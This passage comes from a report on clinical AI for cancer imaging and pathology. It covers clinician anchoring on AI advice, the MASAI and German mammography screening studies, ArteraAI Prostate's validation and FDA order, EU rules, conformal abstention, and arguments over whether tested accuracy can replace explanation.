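Here "own" is the expert's earlier estimate. A value of 0 means that the expert kept that estimate, and 1 means that the expert adopted the AI's. The average was 0.51, about halfway. Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, and the expert first estimates 20% but the AI estimates 40%. If the expert then settles on 30%, the reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5, and the expert wrongly places the sample above the 25% threshold. An expert can therefore make a serious error without fully accepting the AI's estimate. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has already seen.

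Pathologists' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017). In each condition, they changed 19 correct judgements after wrong advice, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but may also lead them to reject good advice. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

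### What doctors and patients say they want

Surveys generally find that clinicians want explanations. In one described by *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, 70% of pathologists and neuropathologists agreed that explanations of image analysis had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, cites two studies in which explanations mattered most when the AI's answer might differ from the clinician's, which is also when a good explanation could most help the patient. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, both patients and physicians demand explainability. These wishes deserve weight, since a patient may want to know the reason for a diagnosis whether or not it improves the doctor's accuracy,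 but they are a poor guide to which explanations improve decisions. Clinicians in the 2024 melanoma experiment became more confident and trusting without becoming measurably more accurate. In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice, although it made a 7.5-point difference to their accuracy when the advice was correct. People may not notice how an explanation affects them, so experiments need to measure their decisions as well as their preferences.

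### From the experiment to the clinic

Most of these experiments were small and included few wrong outputs. With an accuracy of 81%, the first melanoma network would have been wrong on about three of each clinician's 15 images. That is too few to measure precisely how clinicians respond to errors, which matters most for safety. Only eight of the studies in the 2026 systematic review, or 15.7%, had a low risk of bias.

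In the experiments reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* and *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians received only correct advice. A participant who accepted all of it without thinking would have looked like an ideal user. This design can show whether an explanation persuades doctors to accept correct advice, but not whether it also makes them more likely to accept wrong advice.

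When researchers include AI errors in an experiment, they choose how many. If physicians followed boxed advice at the rates seen in the chest X-ray experiment, they would be right in about 76% of cases with an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, and in 89% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. But those rates might change with the AI's error rate, because doctors may stop looking for errors they rarely see, or stop using a system that makes many.

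The experiments were artificial in other ways too. Half the images in the melanoma experiments showed melanoma, whereas most moles in a clinic are plainly harmless, and the dermatologists did not have the patient's history. Rosbach and colleagues created time pressure with a countdown for each image, but the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases waiting. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and none of the experiments measured whether patients lived longer or avoided unnecessary surgery.

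All of them also used tasks in which clinicians could form their own opinion. Doctors often cannot do this for a recurrence score from an outcome-trained model. They might anchor on such a score more strongly than the pathologists did on their percentages, or might dismiss it as impossible to judge.

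## Clinical trials and regulatory tests that leave the criterion unexplained

Unlike reader experiments, a clinical trial can measure what happens to patients when doctors use a model in ordinary care. The people running the trial don't need to know which features the model learned. Regulators can also judge a model by its results and data without asking what its criterion is.

### The steps of validation

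Developers test a model in several ways because each test can miss errors that another would catch.

| Step | What the team does | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients | Tests the model on patients from the same source whom it did not see in training | Memorised training cases |
| External validation | Tests the finished model at other hospitals | Cues that predict the label only at the original hospitals |
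| Calibration | Compares predicted risks with what happened | Risks that are too high or too low, even if the ranking is good |
| Silent prospective use | Runs the model on new patients without showing doctors the output | Technical failures, and changes in machines or patients since the training data |
| Randomised trial | Assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model | Harm, or lack of benefit, once doctors respond to the output |
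| Monitoring after release | Keeps measuring performance in routine use | Drift, or a change in performance over time |

A clinic can check the calibration of Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammograms, by comparing the cancer rates it finds with those the vendor expects. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the vendor expects cancer in 0.25, 4 and 167 of every 1,000 examinations rated low, intermediate and elevated risk, respectively. If a clinic found only 80 cancers per 1,000 elevated-risk examinations, the actual risk would be about half the stated risk. The low-risk figure is much harder to check, because 10,000 such examinations should include only two or three cancers.

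The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of silent use. It first tested Google's mammography system on old images from 115,973 women at five screening services. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The team then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, using a threshold based on images from 2016. At one of the two services involved, it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other, 12.3% compared with 5.3%.

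After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so monitoring the AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. There was an early sign of it in the old images, where the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer machine from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on that manufacturer's older machine.

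A loss of sensitivity is harder to detect than a jump in recalls. In the last four weeks the sites screened about 1,400 women a week, and screening found cancer in roughly 11 of them. If a system's sensitivity for these cancers fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about one more each week, and it could take two months to distinguish that from chance. Cancers that the radiologists also missed would be found only later.

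In the study, the health service's screening software required a reason for each recall, which the AI system does not give. Kelly and colleagues say that both the software and the national guidelines would have to change before the system could replace a human reader.

### MASAI, a randomised trial in breast screening

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the AI system affected women's care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination.

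*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported procedure. Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The trial team told radiologists to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

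The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, after every woman had completed two years of follow-up.

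| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. In this case, the interval cancer rate with AI had to be less than 1.2 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers.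 *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that this reduction was not statistically significant.

The gain in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

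The kinds of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of these were high-grade. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

MASAI tested Transpara's scores and image marks together with a rule for assigning readers and the judgement of 16 radiologists, who knew which examinations had AI support. The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, or how Transpara would perform alone. Its evidence also does not cover hospitals that use a different rule. For example, Linköping University Hospital, which adopted Transpara in 2021, has two radiologists read all examinations with scores of 8 to 10, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness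 of AI-assisted digital* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025). That is about 30% of examinations, compared with 10% under MASAI's rule, so the hospital's rule is probably safer.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists other limits of the trial, which took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It also collected no data on race or ethnicity, so it could not show whether accuracy differed between those groups, as subgroup audits try to do.

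Doctors could check whether Transpara was right about a woman they recalled without knowing its criterion. A radiologist could look at the marked area, and a biopsy could then show whether it was cancer. For women who were not recalled, checking took two years of follow-up, which is slow but much faster than waiting ten years to see whether a cancer recurs.

### Routine use in Germany

Doctors may adapt a system to their own habits in routine use, where no trial team sets the procedure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose case by case whether to use a viewer with the AI system Vara.

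Vara tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist. It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert and the suspicious area, and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function. As a result, the AI group contained fewer women who were likely to have cancer. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference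 of about 8%.

Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan when they learned of this habit. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag. Several other methods gave similar results, and screening with AI also found more cancers in MASAI, where random assignment prevented the problem. The size of the German effect is still less certain than one might expect from a study of nearly half a million women.

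The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. They rejected the other 1,156, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of those alerts were correct. In the AI group, radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that Vara had tagged as normal. They could do this only because they still looked at those images, for a median of 16 seconds per examination, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag or an alert.

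Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias, because radiologists are less inclined to recall a woman whom the system has cleared. If so, the same inclination could make them miss a cancer that the system has missed. Overdiagnosis is another concern, since the clearest increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 such cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancer the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

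The AI models also changed three times during the study, so PRAIM's results describe a series of models, each of which could have had a somewhat different criterion. D'Amour and colleagues found, using photographs of the retina, that two networks with the same standard scores can behave differently on images from a new camera. A hospital that receives an update would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

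### ArteraAI Prostate and a ten-year risk

ArteraAI Prostate estimates the risk that a man's prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of his body, or kill him, within ten years. No biopsy can confirm that estimate. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning on randomized phase III* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers avoided a long wait for outcomes by using old trials. Five randomised trials of radiotherapy had enrolled men between 1992 and 2008, and the organisation that ran them had kept many of the slides. The developers obtained usable slides for 5,654 men, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. Because the trials had fixed the treatments in advance, doctors' choices were less likely to distort the outcomes than in an ordinary hospital archive.

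A network trained without labels turned each patch of tissue into 128 numbers. Software averaged these over all of a man's patches and appended six clinical values: his age, his PSA level, the T category and three values from the Gleason grading. A model built from decision trees then estimated his risk from the combined list. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, the later version 1.1 weights the patches by attention, and version 1.2 combines the images with only age, PSA and T category.

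The developers trained the model on 80% of the men and tested it on the other 20%. They compared it with the risk groups of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. These groups are based on PSA, grade and a physical examination. The figures here exclude men whose slides dated from after treatment.

| Outcome | AUC, Artera's model | AUC, NCCN risk groups |
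|---|---|---|
| Distant spread within 5 years | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Rise in PSA after treatment, within 5 years | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Death from prostate cancer within 10 years | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Death from any cause within 10 years | 0.65 | 0.57 |

A system with only three groups gives many men the same rank, which limits its AUC and makes it easier to beat. The test men also came from the same five trials as the training men, so the test was held-out but not external. *Optimizing clinical risk stratification of localized prostate cancer*, a more sceptical review, puts the gain in AUC over NCCN categories alone at 0.02 to 0.14, depending on the outcome. It also notes that the NCCN endorsed the tool in 2024.

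Little is publicly known about which features the model relies on. Esteva and colleagues sorted about 10 million patches into 25 clusters and asked a pathologist to describe the 20 patches nearest the centre of each. This shows which kinds of tissue the network represents as similar, but not which kinds raise a man's risk. Yamamoto's team in Tokyo and Wulczyn's team at Google went further and linked their clusters to recurrence or to their model's score.

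External tests have since supported the ranking. UroToday's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026) reports a test of version 1.2 on 1,797 men from CHHiP, a British radiotherapy trial with a median follow-up of 14.3 years. Cancer returned in the high-risk group at 5.07 times the rate in the low-risk group (interval 3.77 to 6.81), and the score improved on both the NCCN groups and the British equivalent. However, only 7.2% of the men were in the high-risk group, and the rate in the intermediate-risk group was 1.90 times that in the low-risk group.

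The score also separates higher-risk from lower-risk men among those with more advanced disease, according to *External validation of a digital pathology based multimodal*. Among men whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes or beyond, 11% of those in the top quarter of scores died of the cancer within five years, compared with 3% of the rest. Among men with extensive metastases, the figures were 68% and 48%.

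Those results concern ranking, but a doctor who tells a man that his ten-year risk is 8% needs the number itself to be right. UroToday's report of the CHHiP results covers ranking and overall fit but includes no comparison of predicted and observed risks. That comparison matters because the model was trained on men who joined trials between 1992 and 2008, and better scans and drugs may have lowered the risks since then.

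### Predicting benefit from hormone therapy

Artera also sells a result meant to show whether a man will benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. Hormone therapy deprives the cancer of testosterone, but it can have serious side effects. In a sample report, Artera gives the result as "positive", meaning the man will probably benefit from a short course, or "negative", meaning he probably will not. In the validation study that the report cites, 68% of men had a negative result.

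Testing a claim like this requires treated and untreated men in both groups, and old randomised trials can supply them. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a statement by German radiation oncologists, explains that the developers built the model on four trials and tested it on a fifth, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without a short course of hormone therapy. Among men with a positive result, those who had received hormone therapy lived significantly longer without metastases.

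In a poster, Artera (2023) compared long and short courses of treatment. In 785 men with a positive result, the long course cut the rate of distant spread to 0.55 times that of the short course (interval 0.41 to 0.73). In 407 men with a negative result, the ratio was 1.06, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.84, so the long course could still reduce the rate by more than a third. The difference between the two effects was just significant (p = 0.04). That supports the claim that the marker predicts benefit, but it doesn't show that men with a negative result would gain nothing from the long course.

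A third model sorts men whose cancer has returned after surgery into high-risk and low-risk groups. Morgan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a multimodal artificial intelligence derived digital pathology based*, found that adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy lowered the ten-year rate of metastasis by 21 percentage points in the high-risk group and 2.5 points in the low-risk group. High-risk men would gain more in absolute terms even if the drugs had the same proportional effect on everyone, so this difference alone doesn't show whether the model predicts benefit from hormone therapy or only risk.

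The overall rates of metastasis were 25% in the high-risk group and 8.8% in the low-risk group. If half the men in each group had received hormone therapy, the drugs would have lowered the risk from about 35.5% to 14.5% in the high-risk group and from about 10% to 7.5% in the low-risk group. These reductions of roughly 59% and 25% suggest that the proportional effect differs too, but ruling out chance would require a formal test.

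None of these studies randomly assigned men to care with or without the test, whereas MASAI did this with women. They applied models to slides from finished trials, which can show that the test result is informative but not how doctors and patients act on it. *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker to inform Shared* is the protocol for ASTuTE, an Australian trial in which men and their doctors will use the result when they decide together about hormone therapy.

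### What the FDA required

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025. No similar device was on the market, so the order also created a new category for software that analyses digital images for cancer prognosis. It set the conditions for every later device of that type. FDA (2025) put the category in class II, the middle of its three levels of risk.

Under these conditions, the company must describe the data it used to train, tune and test the software. The training data must cover the variety expected in practice, such as several hospitals, different kinds of patients and difficult cases. The company must show that the device gives reproducible results and provide clinical data that were not used in development and that represent the intended patients, with separate analyses of relevant groups. On the label, it must state which slides and scanners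 the device accepts, what its output means, who should use it, and when it may fail, including for particular groups of patients. It must also instruct doctors there to use the device alongside a complete standard evaluation.

Several of these conditions address errors that audits have found, such as reliance on hospital-specific cues and unequal accuracy between groups. The FDA also limited the device to FDA-cleared scanners that have passed specified checks, and approved in advance a plan for Artera to add more. These scanner rules may be among the most useful parts of the order, because scanners strongly affect pathology models.

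No condition requires the company to explain an individual prediction or to identify the features behind it. The label must contain the information needed to interpret a risk estimate, but it need not say which tissue produced the estimate. The FDA did not require a randomised trial, and the order does not mention calibration by name, although the device outputs only risk estimates.

The authorisation covers only prognosis, meaning the ten-year risks of distant metastasis and death from prostate cancer, for men aged 55 or older whose cancer has not spread and who have not yet been treated. It does not cover predicting benefit from hormone therapy, so a doctor who receives both results should not assume that the FDA has reviewed both.

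### Duties in the European Union

The European Union comes closer to requiring explanations, but its rules mostly do not require them for cancer software. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as it must for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe any ability of the system to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system that gives a score without an explanation can still comply.

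Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but only for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Cancer diagnosis and prognosis are not listed, so a patient whose doctor relied on a recurrence score would generally not have this right. Where the right applies, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is much less than an account of the features a network learned.

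None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Models that decline to answer

A doctor who cannot check a model's criterion might still want to know when the model is likely to be wrong. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis with a Conformalized Uncertainty-Aware* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a set of additions to models that distinguish the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. One part flags slides that are too different from the training data. Another discards patches of the slide that would only add confusion. The third, conformal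 prediction, lets the model abstain when the evidence is unclear.

In its standard form, conformal prediction starts with a set of calibration patients whose diagnoses are known and who were not used in training. For each of them, the software calculates an error score:

error score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis

To be right 95% of the time with 99 calibration patients, the software uses the 95th smallest error score as its limit. Suppose the limit is 0.70. For a new patient, the software keeps every diagnosis with an error score of 0.70 or less, meaning every diagnosis the model considers at least 30% likely. If the model gives 90% to adenocarcinoma and 10% to squamous cell carcinoma, the software keeps only adenocarcinoma. If the model gives them 60% and 40%, the software keeps both and refers the patient to a pathologist.

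Zhang and colleagues tested this on slides from TCGA. With a target of 95%, TRUECAM reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. A pathologist would have had to review those patients to prevent about ten errors. The team also mixed in slides of other cancers to imitate samples sent for the wrong test. The original models often classified these as one of the two types of lung cancer, while TRUECAM reliably detected them first.

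The 95% covers all patients, including those on whom the model abstains. A set that contains both diagnoses is always right, because one of them must be correct. If a model abstained on 40 of 100 patients and was wrong about 5, its error rate among the 60 definite answers would be 8.3%, so a doctor who read "95% reliable" beside a definite answer would be misled.

The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the calibration patients. TRUECAM's check for unusual slides is meant to protect that assumption, but a shortcut can fail without making a slide look unusual. In the earlier worked example, the model relied on a stain that matched recurrence in 95% of patients at the training hospital and in 50% elsewhere. If the calibration patients came from the training hospital, conformal prediction would let the model give a definite answer for every patient, but half of those answers would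 be wrong at other hospitals.

Using calibration patients from the new hospital would change the result. To meet a 95% target, the model would have to abstain on every patient. With a 90% target, it would abstain on half the patients and be right about 80% of the others. A hospital that tried this on patients whose outcomes it already knew would learn that the model was of little use there, but not that the stain was the cause.

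## Whether tested accuracy can replace an explanation

ArteraAI Prostate reached the market although little is publicly known about which tissue patterns raise a man's risk score. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether good test results are enough to justify using such a model. Holm (2023) describes two positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a doctor may use a model's output if the model has passed the kind of tests medicine requires of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs an explanation of why the model gave that output. Cynthia Rudin accepts neither view, because she thinks high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly.

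### London's argument from medical practice

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on tests in 2019. His argument has four premises:

1. Medicine already uses treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Theories about how treatments work have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who did not.
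3. Reading a model would not supply the missing knowledge of causes, because the model has learned only which things go together.
4. A demand for explanations can lead hospitals to choose less accurate models, which harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He concludes that hospitals should use a model only for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, whether or not anyone can explain it.

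*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) answers the first premise by pointing out that doctors would still be better off knowing why lithium works. It adds that medicine does expect some understanding of complex tools. For instance, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that an operator needs to control.

The mastectomy example is a good argument against using a theory in place of a trial, but not against having an explanation as well as a trial. It also concerns a theory of the disease, whereas an explanation of a model concerns the model. Researchers can discover that a network relies on a hospital's stain without any theory of how cancer spreads.

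One case discussed under the third premise is a bigger problem for London's argument than he acknowledges. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. London replies that the network predicted well who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. However, testing the network against recorded deaths would not have revealed this danger, because its predictions matched the records. To discover it, someone had to notice how the network treated asthma or run a trial in which doctors sent some of these patients home. Cinà and colleagues similarly suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial begins.

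They also call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can ask for both. That is true when requiring an explanation doesn't reduce accuracy. London's fourth premise matters when it does, and how much accuracy is lost varies between tasks. Even then, a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors use well could be better for patients than a more accurate one that they ignore. A trial could compare the two.

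### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. They imagine software that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff would be justified in trusting a dose because the software is reliable, even if nobody could follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

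They object to explanations mainly because the software that produces them is usually opaque too. If a doctor doubts a network because she cannot see inside it, she has the same reason to doubt the program that draws its heat maps. Adding a third program to explain the second would raise the same doubt.

People can test an explanation method without reading its code, as Hense and colleagues did by removing patches, so this objection is weaker than it seems. A reliabilist should accept such tests for heat maps as readily as for diagnoses. The objection also does not apply to a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their account does not require transparency.

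*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) treats accuracy as only part of reliability. Durán's example is a network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because accuracy at sorting a set of photographs does not establish that faces reveal criminality. He therefore also requires sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a community of experts. His objection is close to Sullivan's worry about link uncertainty, and it means that a leading defender of opaque models would not accept a high AUC alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory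 to teams of people and AI, and treats complementarity between them as one more sign of reliability.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe, so more evidence of the algorithm's accuracy would not settle their disagreement. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

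### Explanations that rationalise

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue for relying on validation rather than on explanations of single predictions. They accept that explanations can help in studying a model's general behaviour. In a single case, though, a heat map shows only a location, so a radiologist will probably supply her own reason and mistake it for the model's. The map therefore gives her no more reason to trust the output. They prefer rigorous validation in many different populations, with evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not fare worse.

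Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mainly affects images. A doctor can judge whether a glucose level in a medical record is a sensible reason for a prediction, but a pixel has no meaning by itself. This reply is fair for models that use records, but it hardly applies to models that use slides. Even a sensible reason may not be the one that drove the prediction.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, describe many explanations as rationalisations. In the typical method they discuss, a second, simpler algorithm learns to imitate the opaque model's outputs. Its explanation of a prediction need not match how the opaque model produced it, so the doctor gains what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Small changes to an image may also produce a very different explanation. They want regulators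 to ask for more clinical trials of higher-risk devices instead of requiring explanations, and developers to let doctors vary the inputs and see how the output changes.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's calculations. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. Holm compares explanations to the ideal gas law, which is false of every real gas but still helps people understand gases.

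The comparison with the gas law is reasonable, but scientists accept the law because they have tested it against real gases. A heat map would need similar tests against the model it describes, and Fotopoulos found that researchers seldom run them.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin shares the doubts about post hoc explanations but concludes that models should be interpretable from the start, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. In a 2019 paper that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, which nobody would then need, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

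The argument shows that a simpler explanation must leave something out, but it doesn't show that the omission matters. The explanation "the model relied on the chest drain" leaves out nearly everything about the network, yet it would be enough reason to reject the model's diagnosis of a collapsed lung.

Rudin's remedy also depends on whether an interpretable model can perform about as well as an opaque one. It often can when the data are records with a modest number of meaningful entries. Cinà and colleagues cite an interpretable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Babic and colleagues accept this for such data but expect a loss of accuracy with images and genetic sequences. The evidence from cancer imaging is mixed. Mittmann and colleagues based Gleason grades on pathologists' terms without losing accuracy, but AsymMirai ranked patients less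 accurately than Mirai.

Babic and colleagues make an exception that supports Rudin's position. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide who gets one, they think the model should be interpretable even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to a fair procedure with rules set in advance. The same reasoning would apply to a cancer centre that used a risk score to ration a scarce treatment.

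### The comparison with drugs

Much of the argument for validation relies on a comparison with drugs. Babic and colleagues suggest treating medical AI as a "credence good", something people use because they trust someone else's judgement of it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the FDA approved it and other experts have examined it.

A drug's molecule is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's input depends on local equipment. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. The AUC of models that classified cancers by aggressiveness fell by 0.05 on average when researchers trained them on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested them on scans from another. In the London mammography study, a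 threshold based on older images led to far too many recalls.

The contrast with drugs is only partial. London notes that patients in clinics often differ from those in trials, so doctors have to guess how well a drug will work. But a new scanner or stain can change a model's results for every patient in a hospital on the same day, and a drug's effects do not usually change in this way.

This difference is mainly a reason to test models more often, as London also recommends. A heat map for one patient would not have revealed the excess recalls. Knowing in general what a model depends on would be more useful, because a laboratory that knows its model is sensitive to stain can retest it before changing stain supplier. Similarly, doctors who know that the kidneys remove a drug can lower its dose for a patient with kidney failure.

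The comparison with drugs is weakest on the amount of testing. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. If drugs are acceptable without an explanation because trials have shown that they work, the same argument supports only models that have been through comparable trials. MASAI is such a trial, but most of the evidence for cancer models comes from archived cases.

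Models that write out their reasoning also differ from drugs in that their text can persuade doctors that they are working. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) accepts London's argument that clinical studies can justify using an unexplained tool, but warns that written reasoning can look like clinical reasoning and draw doctors away from the evidence about their own patient. A trial of such a model would have to include the text that doctors will see, since it may change what they do.

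### What an explanation is for

In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or organisation to understand and do. The answer depends on the explanation's purpose, and so does the strength of the arguments for validation.

| Purpose | What people need to learn | Whether tests of accuracy can replace it |
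|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Which cues the model relies on across many patients | Partly: a test at a new hospital can reveal a failure but not its cause |
| Deciding one case | Whether the output is likely to be wrong for this patient | Often, if testers measured accuracy in similar patients |
| Scientific discovery | A pattern that people can recognise and study | No |
| Accountability | Who made which choices, and what went wrong | No, but good records may serve better than heat maps |

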